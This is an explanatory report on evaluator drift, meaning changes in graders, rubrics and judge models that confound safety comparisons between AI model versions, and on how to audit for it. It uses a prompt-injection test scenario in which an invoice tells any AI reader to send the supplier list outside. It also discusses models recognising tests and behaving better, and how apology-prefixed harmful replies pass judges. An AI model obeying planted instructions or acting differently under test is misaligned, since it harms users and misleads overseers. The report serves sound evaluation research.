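# Evaluator drift: comparing the safety of AI models when the tests and graders change too

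## What a safety comparison measures

A safety evaluation is a test of how often an AI model causes harm, or helps somebody else to cause it, across a chosen set of situations. Developers run such tests before they release a model. The results bear on whether the model goes out at all, which safeguards go with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. Developers also set the results of successive models side by side, and the statement that a new model is safer than the last one normally rests on a comparison of this kind. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is plain about it: a model that is "safer than its predecessor" is one that "scored better on a set of evals someone built". ("Evals" is the trade's short word for evaluations.)

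Between two releases, a developer may bring in a new grader, reword the grading instructions or replace some of the tasks. The scores then differ partly because the models differ and partly because the measurement does, and a reader can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. One source of this confusion is evaluator drift, a change in the grading that alters the scores for the same behaviour. In this report, the candidate is the new or changed system, and the baseline is the earlier system it is compared with.

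### One evaluation, step by step

Safety evals measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Many are collections of single prompts. For example, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five existing test sets covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and tested 24 language models on them. It was meant to provide a common standard, because developers at the time mostly reported results on narrow selections of tests they chose themselves.

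Models that act as agents need longer tests. Suppose a developer wants to know how often an AI office assistant with access to email and files obeys instructions that an outsider has planted in a document. The tester builds a simulated office and asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices. One invoice contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the supplier list to an outside address. The tester prepares a thousand variations of this scenario. The test conditions are the tasks, the simulated office, the tools, and settings such as the maximum number of steps.

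The assistant then works through each episode while software keeps a rollout record, a full log of the task, inputs, actions, tool results, errors and final state. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, point out that a grader usually looks at only part of this record, which they call a view. The choice of view can determine the result. A grader that receives only the assistant's closing message ("All invoices paid") will pass an episode in which the assistant leaked the supplier list ten steps earlier.

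Next, an evaluator turns each record into a score. The score may be a yes or no, or a number on a scale, in which case somebody has to decide which numbers count as bad. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a current example from the system card, or safety report, of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic measured whether the model internally treated a situation as a test and let that shape a choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through each transcript, a second model scored the transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reported the share of transcripts that scored 6 or above. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, against 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. With this cut-off, if a revised scoring model marked every transcript one point lower, those that used to score exactly 6 would no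 longer count toward the rate, even though the tested model had behaved the same way.

The last step is to combine the thousand scores into one figure, which involves choices such as how to count episodes that crash. Suppose 100 of the thousand office episodes crash before the assistant finishes, and the evaluator marks 45 of the remaining 900 as unsafe. The rate is 5% if the tester leaves out the crashes and 4.5% if the tester counts them as harmless. Testers use both conventions, and readers seldom learn which one applies. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score.

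### Programs, people and judges

Three kinds of evaluator do the scoring. The first is a program that applies a fixed check, such as searching the log of sent mail for the outside address. It costs little to run and always gives the same answer on the same record. But it catches only what its author thought of, so an assistant that copied the supplier list into a publicly shared folder would pass.

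A human grader would notice the folder. People can read a long transcript, weigh the context and recognise a kind of harm that nobody wrote down in advance. But they are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and their standards can shift over a few weeks of grading. At ten minutes a transcript, one person needs about four working weeks to grade a thousand episodes, and the next version of the model adds another thousand to grade.

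That arithmetic largely explains why language models now do so much of the grading. A judge is a language model that receives the record together with a rubric (written instructions on what counts as safe or unsafe) and returns a score. Judges can grade free text, which most programs can't, and they can grade more of it than any team of people could. But *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) refers to several studies that document biases of position and style, meaning that a judge's score can depend on where an answer appears or how it is written. A judge is also a software product with versions, which its maker can update or retire on a schedule unrelated to the safety test that relies on it.

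### The claim in symbols

A little notation keeps the parts separate. Gong and colleagues write S for an AI system, J for the evaluator and E for its environment. With the same letters, and with E standing for the test conditions as a whole, the measured risk of a system is

r(S; J, E) = (episodes that J marks unsafe) ÷ (episodes counted).

J covers everything that turns a record into a rate: the judge (a person or a program), the rubric, the cut-off and how crashes are treated. J and E together form the measuring instrument. Lower values of r are better.

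There is no r(S) in this scheme. A system has a measured risk only under some evaluator and some conditions, much as a runner has a time only over some distance. So "the candidate is safer than the baseline" has to mean something like

r(candidate; J, E) < r(baseline; J, E),

with the same J and the same E on both sides. If the baseline scores 8% and the candidate 5%, the three points between them are a system change, a difference between the two systems under one fixed instrument.

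Often, though, a developer has this month's figure for the candidate and a baseline figure from last year's report. If J or E has changed since then, the three-point gap can no longer be attributed to the systems alone. Running more episodes does not help, because it reduces only the error due to chance. With a thousand episodes per system, the gap between 8% and 5% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. With a hundred thousand, the standard error falls to about 0.1, but whatever the change in J or E contributed to the gap remains.

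### One model, two scores

How large can that contribution be? A case from outside safety gives an idea, because in it the system did not change at all. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2023 its users noticed that LLaMA-65B, a language model from Meta, scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test in question was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. For Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, staff put the same models through three pieces of code that all claimed to run MMLU: the original code from Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the Harness, a library from the research group EleutherAI on which the leaderboard relied. Some of the results, in per cent correct:

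| Model | HELM | Berkeley | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

The same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, scored 63.7 under one piece of code and 48.8 under another. All three evaluators were programs that checked multiple-choice answers against a key, one of the simplest kinds of grading, with no judge or human grader involved.

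But they checked in different ways. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The Berkeley code picked the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM picked the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary, so a model lost the point if an unrelated word came first, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed, because the Harness left out an opening line that named the subject of the questions and added the word "Choices" before the options. In the notation above, both J and E changed, and the table cannot show how much of the 14.9 points is due to each.

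No single correction can repair the Harness scores, because the size of the error depends on the model under test. Compared with HELM, the Harness score was 14.9 points lower for LLaMA-65B, almost the same for LLaMA-7B, and 7.7 points higher for GPT-NeoX-20B. The order of the models also changed, so a team that replaced LLaMA-65B with Falcon-40B would have reported a gain of 3.9 points under the Harness and a loss of 6.6 under HELM.

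Hugging Face illustrated the danger with an imaginary engineer who reproduces LLaMA-65B perfectly, tests the copy with the Harness, compares the score with Meta's published figure and concludes that the training has gone badly wrong. The fix was tedious and expensive. Volunteers rewrote the Harness code to match the Berkeley version, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard.

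### Instrumentation, and the reading scores of 1986

Education researchers already had a name for this problem, instrumentation, which means a change in the measuring device or in the people who observe and score. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), by Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, lists it among the rival explanations that an experimenter has to exclude before crediting a treatment with a difference between "before" and "after". For example, a spring scale stretches with use, and observers gain practice or get tired. Essay graders may be stricter in June than in January, so Campbell and Stanley suggested shuffling the early and late essays together and hiding from the graders which were which.

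The best-documented large case came two decades later, in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the test programme that tracks what American schoolchildren know. Its 1986 results showed a steep fall in reading scores since 1984. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes the drop among 17-year-olds as too drastic to be credible. Scores had fallen less among 9-year-olds and risen slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that apparently nothing like it had happened in the programme's 18 years, and that officials were holding the results back while they investigated.

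Much had changed between the two tests. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) had set out a new definition of which ages were eligible, a single testing period in the spring instead of three spread over the school year, and coverage of four subject areas. The questions also appeared in different places in the booklets, next to different questions. NAEP's statistical model treated questions as interchangeable measures of reading ability, equally informative wherever they appeared, so it could not take these moves into account.

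The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, first looked for mistakes. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes in procedure as a cause, or estimate the effect of those changes from the data they had. The children tested in 1984 had taken the old version and those tested in 1986 had all taken the new one, so a change in how well children read would have looked the same in the scores as a change in the test.

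The existing scores could not show whether the decline was real, so experts argued from plausibility and reached different but reasonable conclusions. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that most of a 15-member review panel blamed the test. The 1986 session had come 22 days earlier than the one in 1984, and pupils had had to answer more background questions, which may have hurt the weaker ones most. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were too high, since new graduation requirements might have pushed weak students out of school and so out of the sample. Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics was a likely cause among struggling nine-year-olds. Edward Haertel, the panel's chairman, replied that curricula do not change that fast.

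In 1988 NAEP collected new data by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students. Haertel explains that in such a "bridge study", comparable groups take the old and the new version at the same time, so any difference beyond chance comes from the version. Analysts can then remove that effect from the earlier comparison. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues reported the findings in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), they concluded that the steep declines probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. With that effect removed, scores had fallen slightly at all three ages, and by 1988 they were back at their 1984 level. Chall had therefore been right that there was a decline, though it was small. For the 13-year-olds, the change of test had made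 a slight fall look like a slight rise.

The repair was incomplete. The investigators said that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP never restored the 1986 reading scores to its published trend. The repair also took two years and a new round of testing, because the students tested in 1986 had aged and could not be retested as 17-year-olds. An AI developer is better off in this respect if it has kept the baseline model, because the weights do not change and the developer can run them again under the new test.

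The 1990 report ended with the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits it to Albert Beaton and calls it a guiding rule for NAEP, but the same passage adds that education is not static and that content areas mature and curricula evolve. NAEP has changed its measure several times since 1990. When it revised its long-running reading and mathematics tests in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures in parallel, and Haertel reports that the results differed by just a few points.

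## What evaluator drift is and what it is not

Evaluator drift is a change in the evaluator, intended or not, that alters the scores it gives to the same behaviour. In NAEP, the effect of a change in the test could be separated from a change in the pupils only after comparable groups had taken both versions. AI testers can make the same kind of comparison for the grader alone by having the old and new evaluators score the same existing rollout records. Because the AI system does not run again, any lasting difference between the two sets of scores comes from the evaluator.

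In the notation r(S; J, E), drift is a change in J. Examples include a provider's unannounced update to a judge, a reworded rubric, a cut-off that moves from 6 to 7, and a new rule for crashed episodes. Correcting an obvious mistake in a rubric is also drift, because it makes this year's figure incomparable with last year's even though it improves the grading. New tasks or tools change E instead, so they aren't drift. They can make results just as hard to compare, but rescoring the old records won't reveal the problem, because those records don't show how the baseline would have handled the new tasks.

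### Two uses of one term

Gong and colleagues use "evaluator drift" to mean a change in the evaluator's criteria, and distinguish it from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator causes. Li (2026) makes the same distinction in *Who Drifted* for companies that monitor a product with a judge. When the average score falls, a team that wrongly blames the product may withdraw it even though it hasn't got worse, while a team that wrongly blames the judge may dismiss a real regression.

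NHI Management Group's *Evaluator Drift*, a glossary entry for security teams, uses the term for nearly the opposite case, in which the evaluator stays the same while users, policies and threats change. One example is a moderation grader that keeps approving borderline posts after attackers have learned how to word them to pass its rubric. The entry adds that definitions vary. *What Is Evaluation Drift?*, from Arize, a company that sells monitoring software, includes both meanings, along with outdated reference answers and systems that have adapted to the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "meta-evaluation drift" for a problem in chains of models that grade one another's grading, where the models can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgement.

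An unchanged evaluator that no longer fits its job is better described as stale. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks for this. Its judges assess short messages that tell members why they might like a title. Kong and colleagues expect even a well-tuned judge to agree less with human raters as the catalogue and ideas about what makes a good explanation change. So each week at least three people grade each of about 300 explanations. An alert goes off if the judge's agreement with the majority verdict is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. The alert did not go off during a five-week test.

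Evaluator drift and staleness need separate names because they require opposite fixes. Replacing or retraining a stale evaluator causes drift, and keeping an evaluator fixed to prevent drift lets it go stale.

### Two systems under two judges

Suppose a developer measured last year how often its model gave harmful responses, and got 8%. This year it tests a new model with a new judge on the same tasks and gets 5%. The published report shows a fall of three points. Had the developer also scored each system with the other judge, it might have found the following (the figures are invented):

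| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 8% | 3% |
| New system | 11% | 5% |

The new system does three points worse than the old one under the old judge and two points worse under the new judge. The reported improvement appears only when the old system's score from the old judge is compared with the new system's score from the new judge.

A before-and-after report gives only the top left and bottom right cells, and those two figures are compatible with almost any values in the other two. If the new judge had given the old system 5% and the old judge had given the new system 8%, the systems would have been equally harmful and the whole fall would have been drift. If those two numbers had been swapped, the whole fall would have been a real improvement, but the report would have been the same in both cases as in the original example.

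With all four cells, the reported difference splits into a system change and a drift. Write S₀ and S₁ for the old and new systems and J₀ and J₁ for the old and new judges, and leave out E, which stays the same. One way to split the difference is to add and subtract r(S₁; J₀), the new system's score under the old judge:

r(S₁; J₁) − r(S₀; J₀) = [r(S₁; J₀) − r(S₀; J₀)] + [r(S₁; J₁) − r(S₁; J₀)]

−3 = (+3) + (−6).

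The first bracket is the system change under the old judge, and the second is the drift on the new system's records. But the developer could just as well add and subtract r(S₀; J₁), the old system's score under the new judge:

r(S₁; J₁) − r(S₀; J₀) = [r(S₁; J₁) − r(S₀; J₁)] + [r(S₀; J₁) − r(S₀; J₀)]

−3 = (+2) + (−5).

Both equations are correct. They disagree about the size of the system change (3 points or 2) and about the size of the drift (6 points or 5), and the disagreement is the same in each case. It is the interaction:

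I = [r(S₁; J₁) − r(S₀; J₁)] − [r(S₁; J₀) − r(S₀; J₀)] = 2 − 3 = −1.

So the reported fall is the sum of a system change of +3 under the old judge, a drift of −5 on the old system's records, and an interaction of −1. Unless the interaction is zero, the size of the system change depends on the judge, so the developer has to say which judge was used.

### Why no constant correction works

Neither adding a fixed number of points nor multiplying by a fixed factor corrects for the new judge's leniency on both systems. On the old system's records, the new judge's figure is 3%, which is 5 points below the old judge's 8%. Adding 5 points to the new judge's 5% for the new system gives 10%, but the old judge's figure is 11%. Adding 6 points gives the correct 11% for the new system but 9% instead of 8% for the old one. Multiplying by the factor that turns 3% into 8% turns 5% into 13.3%.

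These numbers could arise if the new judge passes any harmful response that carries a warning and otherwise agrees with the old judge. Suppose that out of every 100 responses, the old system gives 8 harmful ones, 5 of them with a warning, and the new system gives 11, 6 of them with a warning. The new judge then passes 5 harmful responses from the old system and 6 from the new one. The difference of one response per 100 is the interaction.

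The general formula follows from writing each rate as a sum over kinds of behaviour. Let p(x) be the share of a system's episodes that show behaviour x, and let J(x) be 1 if the judge marks that behaviour unsafe and 0 if it doesn't. The measured risk is the sum of p(x)·J(x), and the interaction comes out as

I = Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] · [J₁(x) − J₀(x)],

where the subscripts again stand for old and new. A behaviour contributes only if the new system shows it more or less often than the old one did and the two judges disagree about it. If a judge that gives graded scores simply added the same amount to every one, the sum would be zero, because each system's shares add up to one.

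Interactions can be much larger than a point. In the leaderboard case, HELM and the Harness differed by 10.5 points over the effect of replacing LLaMA-65B with Falcon-40B. (That interaction belongs to the whole measuring instrument, prompts included.)

Could a more flexible correction do the job, one that stretches some parts of the scale more than others? Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give a model that shows when it can. Their judges score research proposals, and the model describes a judge as something that assesses an item on several criteria, weighs them together, adds an offset and converts the result into a score:

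s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the list of assessments, w the weights, b the offset and g an increasing function. If a new version changes only b, every item shifts by the same amount inside the brackets, the order of the items stays the same, and a conversion from old scores to new ones works. If the weights change relative to one another, some pairs of items change order. Two items with the same old score can then have different new scores, which no function of the old score can reproduce. The warning example is of this kind, because the old judge gave the same verdict on harmful responses with and without a warning, and the new one doesn't. Zhang and Yang prescribe rescoring the items themselves. They also describe a third possibility, in which g flattens until most items receive the same score, and they advise against using a judge in that state.

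### A changed model behind an unchanged name

When companies update the models they host, they often keep the same name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites the well-known example of the model behind ChatGPT, whose March and June 2023 versions behaved differently on several tasks. Such an update is evaluator drift if the model is the judge, but a system change if the model is the one under test, even if the tester believes the system stayed the same.

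*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an apparent case of the second kind. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as evaluator, the effect under study had an average strength of 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026. Eight runs in June, with the same protocol and the same dated model name, all gave exactly zero. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update. This is an inference by elimination from a single case, but it suggests that a dated model name offers less protection than it appears to.

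Scores can change between model generations even when the evaluator is constant. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All twelve models answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and refusals, under the same three prompt templates, and the same program extracted and checked the answers. From one generation to the next, a benchmark score rose or fell by 8.00 percentage points on average.

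Scores would move somewhat by chance even between identical models. To estimate how much, Fan and colleagues pooled each family's results on each benchmark and template into a single rate of correct answers, then simulated three generations that all shared that rate, repeating the simulation 5,000 times. The simulated scores moved by 2.22 points on average, and the observed movement was 3.6 times as large. Scores got worse in 19 of the 40 steps between neighbouring generations, so the movement was not steady progress. Qwen's truthfulness score, for example, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

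Fan and colleagues call their measure the "Score Drift Rate", but it measures only system change in this report's terms, because the evaluator and the questions stayed the same. The audit covered only models with up to 12 billion parameters, four of its five benchmarks were non-standard variants, and its simulation treats results as independent even though they share questions and models. Despite these limits, it is a useful check on the opposite mistake, where a developer sees a safety score jump by eight points between releases and assumes that the grader must have changed.

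### Judges that disagree with themselves

The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same record from one run to the next. Testers usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did both with four judges from Google and Anthropic and ran each one ten times on the same answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs on one benchmark, while the least stable judge changed almost 10%. The cause is probably how cloud services batch and route requests, though Ayyagari did not test that.

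Most of this noise cancels out in totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, changed about 5% of its verdicts, but none of the ten models it ranked switched between beating and losing to the reference model. Results from the two Claude Sonnet judges were less reassuring, because which models were in their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between two runs.

For judges like these, "the score it gives" has to mean the average over repeated runs. A single changed verdict is not evidence of drift. The tester needs to know how often the old version's verdicts vary between repeated runs before interpreting how often the new version's verdicts differ from them.

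The choice of test episodes also adds chance error, which affects the interaction more than the other terms. In the invented example, with a thousand records per system and perfectly repeatable judges, the interaction of −1 point would have a standard error of about one point. The developer could be fairly confident that the new system was worse under either judge, but could not tell whether a constant correction would have worked.

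### Graders whose standards move

Human graders change too, sometimes within the hour. The standard description is in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), which reports a study of nine people using a tool for building automatic checks of a model's output. The model had to pull the names of people, companies and other entities out of 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any answer that included anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant said of the criteria, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

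Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift". It can cause evaluator drift but is not the same thing. People who are still working out what they want need to revise their criteria, and a grader who refuses to may just be consistently wrong. (One participant gave a bad grade to an output he or she thought acceptable, to stay in line with earlier grades.) If graders see the baseline's and the candidate's outputs shuffled together, as Campbell and Stanley advised for essays, their changing standards affect both systems alike. If they finish the baseline first, they judge the candidate by different standards, which can distort the comparison.

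Over months the effect can be large. Chen and colleagues measured it on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". They selected 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Visitors compared fourteen of the pairs often in both years, and the share rose for each of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

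A change in who was voting apparently doesn't fully explain the rise, because it also appeared among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for a month or more, at 1.90 points a month. (They identified voters by network address, which is imperfect.) Later arrivals were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions are another possible cause. The public data contain no question texts, but the rise persisted after controls for language, topic and difficulty. Most likely, people got used to better AI and judged the older models by that higher standard.

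Voters' preferences between two models barely changed, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The harshness also affected nearly all models about equally. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. In terms of the two-by-two table, the drift was large and the interaction small, so a simple correction removed most of the rise here.

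Standards can also loosen. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and the AI-written ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave than in the first. But a human-written idea that appeared unchanged in both waves gained 0.44 points. Subtracting that gain turns the apparent improvement into a loss of 0.15 points. The subtraction assumes that the raters' standards loosened equally for both kinds of idea (zero interaction), which cannot be established by repeating a human-written idea.

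### When the evaluator stays the same

A comparison can also go wrong when the evaluator has not changed. For example, the candidate may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The judge may then grade every record correctly, and rescoring will not reveal the problem, because the records do not accurately represent how the candidate behaves outside the test.

A fixed bias is not evaluator drift, and many fixed biases do little harm to a comparison. If a judge wrongly flags an extra 2% of episodes from every system, the error cancels when one system's rate is subtracted from the other's. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, systems with true harmful-response rates of 8% and 11% are measured at 4% and 5.5%. This understates the gap but keeps the systems in the right order. A fixed bias becomes a problem when it depends on something that differs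 between the two systems, such as their style.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, show how strong such a bias can be in safety grading. They collected 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, child sexual abuse material, toxicity and sexually explicit content, and asked eleven language models which response in each pair was safer. Then they altered the responses without changing the harmful content. The most effective alteration was adding an apology at the start. For example, one response consisted of ten tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. The altered version began with an apology and a statement that the model could not respond, followed by the same ten tweets.

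In one test the judge compared a response with its own apologetic copy, so the right answer was always a tie. In a more realistic test, it compared responses from two different models, with the apology added to all the responses from one of them. Some of the results:

| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy (points) | Shift in a model's win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
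| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

GPT-4 Turbo rated the apologetic copy safer almost every time. Command R tended to favor the copy without the apology, so two developers using different judges could have reached opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. Reversing the order of the responses changed win rates by up to 29 points, while longer wording made little difference in the realistic test. Judges that agreed more with human graders were not reliably less affected by these changes. A panel of three judges, chosen so that their biases would offset one another, reduced the effect of the apology but did not remove it. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

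Such a judge can distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the baseline and the candidate both give harmful responses 8% of the time, but training has taught the candidate to open with an apology. The judge passes half of the harmful responses that begin this way, so it reports 8% for the baseline and 4% for the candidate, and the developer announces that harmful responses have halved.

This is not evaluator drift, because the judge would give every old record the same score today as it did last year. A team that checked only for changes in the judge would find none. The four-point difference comes from a system change, specifically a change in how polite the system's responses are. A fixed evaluator makes two scores comparable, but it can't guarantee that the difference between them is a difference in harm.

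The two-by-two table still helps if the second column holds careful human verdicts instead of a newer judge's. The human verdicts would give 8% for both the baseline and the candidate, while the judge gives 8% for the baseline and 4% for the candidate. The four-point discrepancy is again an interaction. Because the two columns agree perfectly on the baseline, the developer needs human verdicts on the candidate's responses too in order to find it.

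A fixed judge can become less accurate as candidate models become more capable, as well as when their style changes. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem, using answers from weaker models that solved about a quarter of the problems. When these judges were given answers from stronger models that solved nearly half, their accuracy fell for all three base models and all three training methods. Retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers helped every time. But a retrained judge is a new evaluator, so a developer who adopts one has to score the baseline again.

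## How scores move when a judge is replaced or reworded

In 2026 several teams measured evaluator drift by having two evaluators score the same recorded material. Some compared successive versions of one judge, and others compared different wordings or grading procedures.

Zhang and Yang, whose formula for a judge appeared in the previous section, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They name three things that a new version of a judge can change: origin (how high or low the scores are overall), order (how the items rank) and resolution (how finely the scores distinguish between items).

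### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They assembled 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, with soundness ratings and flaws identified by human reviewers. Neighbouring versions from three families of open models scored proposals from this set under the same instructions. Because the models' weights were public, Zhang and Yang could fix the exact version of each judge. They locked their analysis plan before each of six stages and made 14,882 calls to the judges in total.

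Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the rest formed the pool. The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. "Separation" is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
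| Shift on pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation, old → new | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs of proposals with equal scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Top 30% of proposals replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen became more lenient by roughly half a point on both the anchors and the pool, which refutes the assumption about newer judges. It also became better at telling clean proposals from flawed ones.

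The direction of Gemma's average shift is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the pool includes zero. The average is small, but the new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest-rated third. If a safety judge changed in this way, no single constant could correct the scores of both the baseline and the candidate.

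Mistral's average score also became more lenient, but that shift means little because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. The software raised no errors, and the judge's replies were complete and readable, with justifications specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of defects, the new version listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), which the old version had failed to do. The judge could still find defects but no longer reflected them in its scores. A safety judge with this problem would report nearly the same rate for any two systems.

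Some of the turnover in the top 30% is run-to-run noise, so Zhang and Yang had each version score the pool a second time. The old Qwen replaced 24% of its own top 30% and the new Qwen 29%, so most of the 37% turnover would have happened without an upgrade. They estimate that changing versions added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The Mistral estimate implies a total of about 34%, which is hard to reconcile with the 59% in the table. When 93% of proposals share a score, the selection depends mostly on how the software breaks ties, so neither figure is very reliable.

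### Whether the new judge simply knew more

A gap between versions may arise simply because the new judge has information the old one lacked, possibly including the published paper behind a proposal. The new Qwen could identify 29% of the proposals it was tested on, compared with 12% for the old one. If this explains the gap, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores together.

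Zhang and Yang tried this with Qwen and Gemma. A model from a third family extracted neutral facts from each proposal, such as which datasets it would use, and both versions received the same list. The gap shrank by an average of 0.06 SD across the two families, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also tested a placebo list of general statements about the research field, which were no help in judging the proposal. For Qwen, the gap was 0.32 SD without a list, 0.24 with the real facts and 0.15 with the placebo. Any effect the lists had seems to have come from having extra text rather than from its content.

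A stronger version of the test supplied a short list of defects drawn from the human reviews. This narrowed Qwen's gap, but a preplanned replication on Mistral found no effect.

These results suggest that differences in background knowledge are not the main cause, though they don't settle the matter. The neutral facts overlapped with only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had identified, and the defect lists with 29%. Evidence written by experts might do better. Adding context to the prompt is therefore not a dependable way for a developer to make a new judge score like the old one.

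### Calibrate, rescore or withhold

When only the origin changes, the remedy is calibration, the conversion from old scores to new ones described in the previous section. Zhang and Yang tested this on two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter on 220 proposals, and for 33% of them only one of the two scores reached the acceptance mark of 6. A conversion fitted to the anchors reduced that share to 19%.

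Calibration corrects averages much better than it corrects individual items. For Qwen and Gemma, even a straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. If the new judge ranks items in a different order, the tester has to rescore the old items with it. If the new judge gives nearly every item the same score, rescoring won't help, and the tester should keep using the old judge.

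A model withheld as a judge from one task may still be useful as a judge on others. Mistral's collapse onto one score depended partly on the wording of the instructions. Paraphrasing them reduced the share of anchors given the most common score from 90% to 65% and raised the SD of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53. The old version's SD was 0.94 with the original wording and 0.87 with the paraphrase. Changing the temperature made little difference.

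The collapse also depended on the task. Zhang and Yang gave the same judges 48 pieces of code, half with a planted bug. The new Mistral put only 31% of its scores on one value and separated good code from bad almost as well as its predecessor, although it was 0.79 SD more lenient. Qwen, which had shifted clearly on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's drift on one safety test and apply the result to another.

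### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang turned these distinctions into an audit that takes about 200 calls to the judges. Both versions score a small set of anchors, several times each, and the tester then asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half of the anchors the same score, or separate clean from flawed anchors by less than 0.30 SD? If so, withhold it.
2. Do the two versions rank the anchors less alike than either version does on a second run? If so, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
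3. Do the two versions put more than 10% of the anchors on opposite sides of the pass mark? If so, calibrate.

The anchors must include some items known to be good and some known to be bad. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws could not be used to compare clean items with flawed ones. With a deliberate mix, about 24 anchors were enough for judges that were working properly.

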